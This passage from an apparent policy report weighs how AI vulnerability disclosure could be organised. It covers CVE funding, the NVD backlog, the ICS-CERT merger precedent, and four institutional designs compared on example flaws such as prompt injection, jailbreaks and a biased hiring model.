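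The immediate threat to the CVE programme's funding has passed. According to CSO (2026), the CVE Board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March". *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (Brumfield, 2026) reports that CISA and MITRE renegotiated the contract to remove the approaching expiry date, and Brumfield's sources say the programme now appears to have a protected line in CISA's budget. But it still depends on one government, and O'Flaherty (2026) notes in *CISA's CVE program shake-up* that many experts have criticised it as a single point of failure.

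Supporters of separation can cite this episode to argue that AI disclosure shouldn't depend on a catalogue that came within a day of losing its contract. Supporters of integration can reply that the catalogue survived because security teams around the world needed it and said so. A new AI catalogue would have fewer users to defend it and might close without much protest. The case for integration seems stronger, at least until an AI centre has secure funding of its own.

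A lapse in the CVE contract also wouldn't have stopped all coordination. CERT/CC could still have contacted vendors and negotiated embargoes, although customers would have found it harder to match the resulting advisories to their software. An AI centre that used CVE IDs could prepare for such a lapse by giving every case its own reference number as well.

The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has a more persistent problem, a backlog that began in early 2024. Its staff at NIST enrich CVE records by adding severity scores and lists of affected products. NIST (2026) reports that submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025. Staff enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still couldn't clear the backlog.

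On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. According to eSecurity Planet's *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges* (2026), NIST now prioritises vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, those that affect US federal systems and those in software the government has designated as critical. The rest still appear in the database, but NIST has not scheduled a date to enrich them. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the CNA has already supplied one.

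This weakens the argument about defenders' tools. A prompt injection flaw in a small company's assistant could get a CVE ID, but NIST could indefinitely delay adding the product list that helps customers find it. If NIST again enriched 42,000 records this year, it would cover well under half of the more than 100,000 already published. AI flaws need longer descriptions than most, so a shortage of analysts could affect them more.

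But a separate catalogue would need analysts too, and if NIST can't hire enough of them for the database that federal agencies rely on, a new body can't assume it will do better. The best available response for both kinds of system is for the organisation that assigns an ID to supply complete information at the start. CISA's September framework for the CVE Program moves in this direction by making the content of records one of four areas for improvement, along with governance, participation and data infrastructure. *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026) reports that NIST asked the public for ideas on automating the NVD, with a deadline of 13 October.

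In Europe, a different group launched GCVE, an alternative to CVE, on 7 January 2026. *Policy Pulse* describes GCVE as decentralised, which should make it less dependent on any one funder. But the same bug could end up with both a CVE and a GCVE number, so GCVE involves the same trade-off between resilience and consistency as an AI catalogue.

### The precedent of industrial control systems

Industrial control systems run facilities such as power stations, water plants and production lines. A flaw in one can cause physical damage, and an operator may have to wait for a planned shutdown to fix it. The US government had a specialist team for these systems, ICS-CERT. The team's 2012 web page, *Control Systems Security Program (CSSP)*, lists coordinating vulnerability disclosure among the team's duties.

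Carnegie Mellon University reports that McIlvenny sees the history of industrial control systems and cloud computing as a precedent for merging AI with cybersecurity. Broadly, specialists handled control systems for several years and then joined the general organisation. The full history is less clear-cut, which makes it a poor precedent for complete separation at any stage.

In early 2017, before the merger, ICS-CERT (2017) described itself as part of the NCCIC, the Department of Homeland Security's general cybersecurity centre. It also identified flaws by the same CVE IDs as everyone else. Chemical Facility Security News' *ICS-CERT Publishes Two Advisories* (2017) describes an October advisory that used them for two flaws in VTScada, a control-system product. Customers could therefore follow the specialists' advice without learning a second numbering system.

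In 2017 the NCCIC combined similar functions that ICS-CERT and its general counterpart, US-CERT, had performed separately. It kept a laboratory with samples of control-system equipment, where analysts could test malicious software, and committed $17 million in new funding to control-system security, according to NCCIC's *Our Mission*. CISA, the NCCIC's successor, retired both teams' names on 24 February 2023 (CISA, 2023).

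It is harder to tell whether the merger improved anything. Officials promised "no impact to the technical expertise and services" on which people relied. The blog Chemical Facility Security News (2018) quoted this promise and complained that outsiders struggled to work out what was happening. There don't seem to be public figures comparing how quickly the teams handled reports before and after the merger. The merger shows that a government can keep specialist equipment and duties when it combines teams, but not that the change helped vendors fix flaws sooner.

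Control systems also fitted the CVE system more easily than AI does. Their flaws were security vulnerabilities in products with named vendors and versions, and specialists were needed to understand the equipment and the consequences of failure. The comparison works well for a hijacked email assistant, less well for a jailbreak, and hardly at all for a biased hiring model. To handle reports about the hiring model, the host organisation would have to cover a new kind of harm as well as bring in new staff.

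### Four possible designs

The table compares four ways of organising AI disclosure, using three of the flaws discussed earlier.

| Design | Hijacked email assistant | Jailbreak that works on five chatbots | Biased hiring model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full separation | May pass back and forth between two coordinators | AI centre contacts all five developers | AI centre handles it if its scope includes bias |
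| Full integration | Ordinary CVE process | Public notice, probably without a CVE ID | Probably rejected |
| One intake with specialist teams | AI and security staff work on one case | AI team tests the models, and coordinators manage the embargo | A team for non-security harms handles it, if the host may have one |
| Federated bodies with a shared format | One body leads and copies in the others | The first body to receive it alerts the rest | Goes to a body that deals with discrimination |

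Full separation makes most sense for harms with no security component, because few of those cases would need to move between channels. But an investigation can uncover a security component later. For example, a discrimination complaint about a hiring model would also become a security case if investigators found that an attacker had poisoned the training data to make the model reject older applicants.

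Full integration would be the cheapest design and could start immediately. It would work well for software bugs and most prompt injections, especially if the CVE Program published the AI guidance its working group has drafted. But it would leave out many of the reports that led people to propose a disclosure centre.

A single intake with specialist teams would address misrouting directly, because reporters wouldn't have to decide whether a flaw was in the model or the application, and staff could transfer a case without opening a new one. CERT/CC and its parent institute's AI team already work this way on reports from FLARE-AI. Expanding that arrangement would require more staff, and some of their time would have to be set aside for AI reports because of the volume of software bugs.

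The biased hiring model is the difficult case because CERT/CC's experience and reputation are in security, and its funders might not want it to judge discrimination. It could accept the report and refer it to a suitable regulator or civil-rights organisation, so the applicant would at least not have to find one. A single intake would also concentrate risk, because a break-in or a budget cut could affect every kind of report at once.

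A federation would spread that risk. The CVE Program is already a federation of sorts, with 502 CNAs at the end of March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The CNAs can work independently because they share a record format and rules about scope, and because CNAs of last resort cover products that no other CNA does. A common file format such as FLARE-AI's would provide only the shared format. Without scope rules and a body of last resort, five bodies might contact the same developer about one jailbreak while none took responsibility for the hiring model.

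A federation for AI flaws would need to decide who leads each case. The first member to open a case could lead it until another formally took over, and one member could agree to accept any case the others declined. These rules would cost far less than a new centre, but they would work only if members gave up some control over timing and publicity.

A single national intake can be part of an international federation. CERT/CC could run the main American intake, supported by specialists, and exchange records in a common format with AVID, the OECD and coordinators in other countries. This would be easier to build than a single worldwide centre, because foreign governments and developers may not want to report every unfixed flaw to an organisation funded by the United States. A coordinator in Japan, for example, could keep the working prompts within the country and share only a general description,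 the affected models and a proposed publication date.
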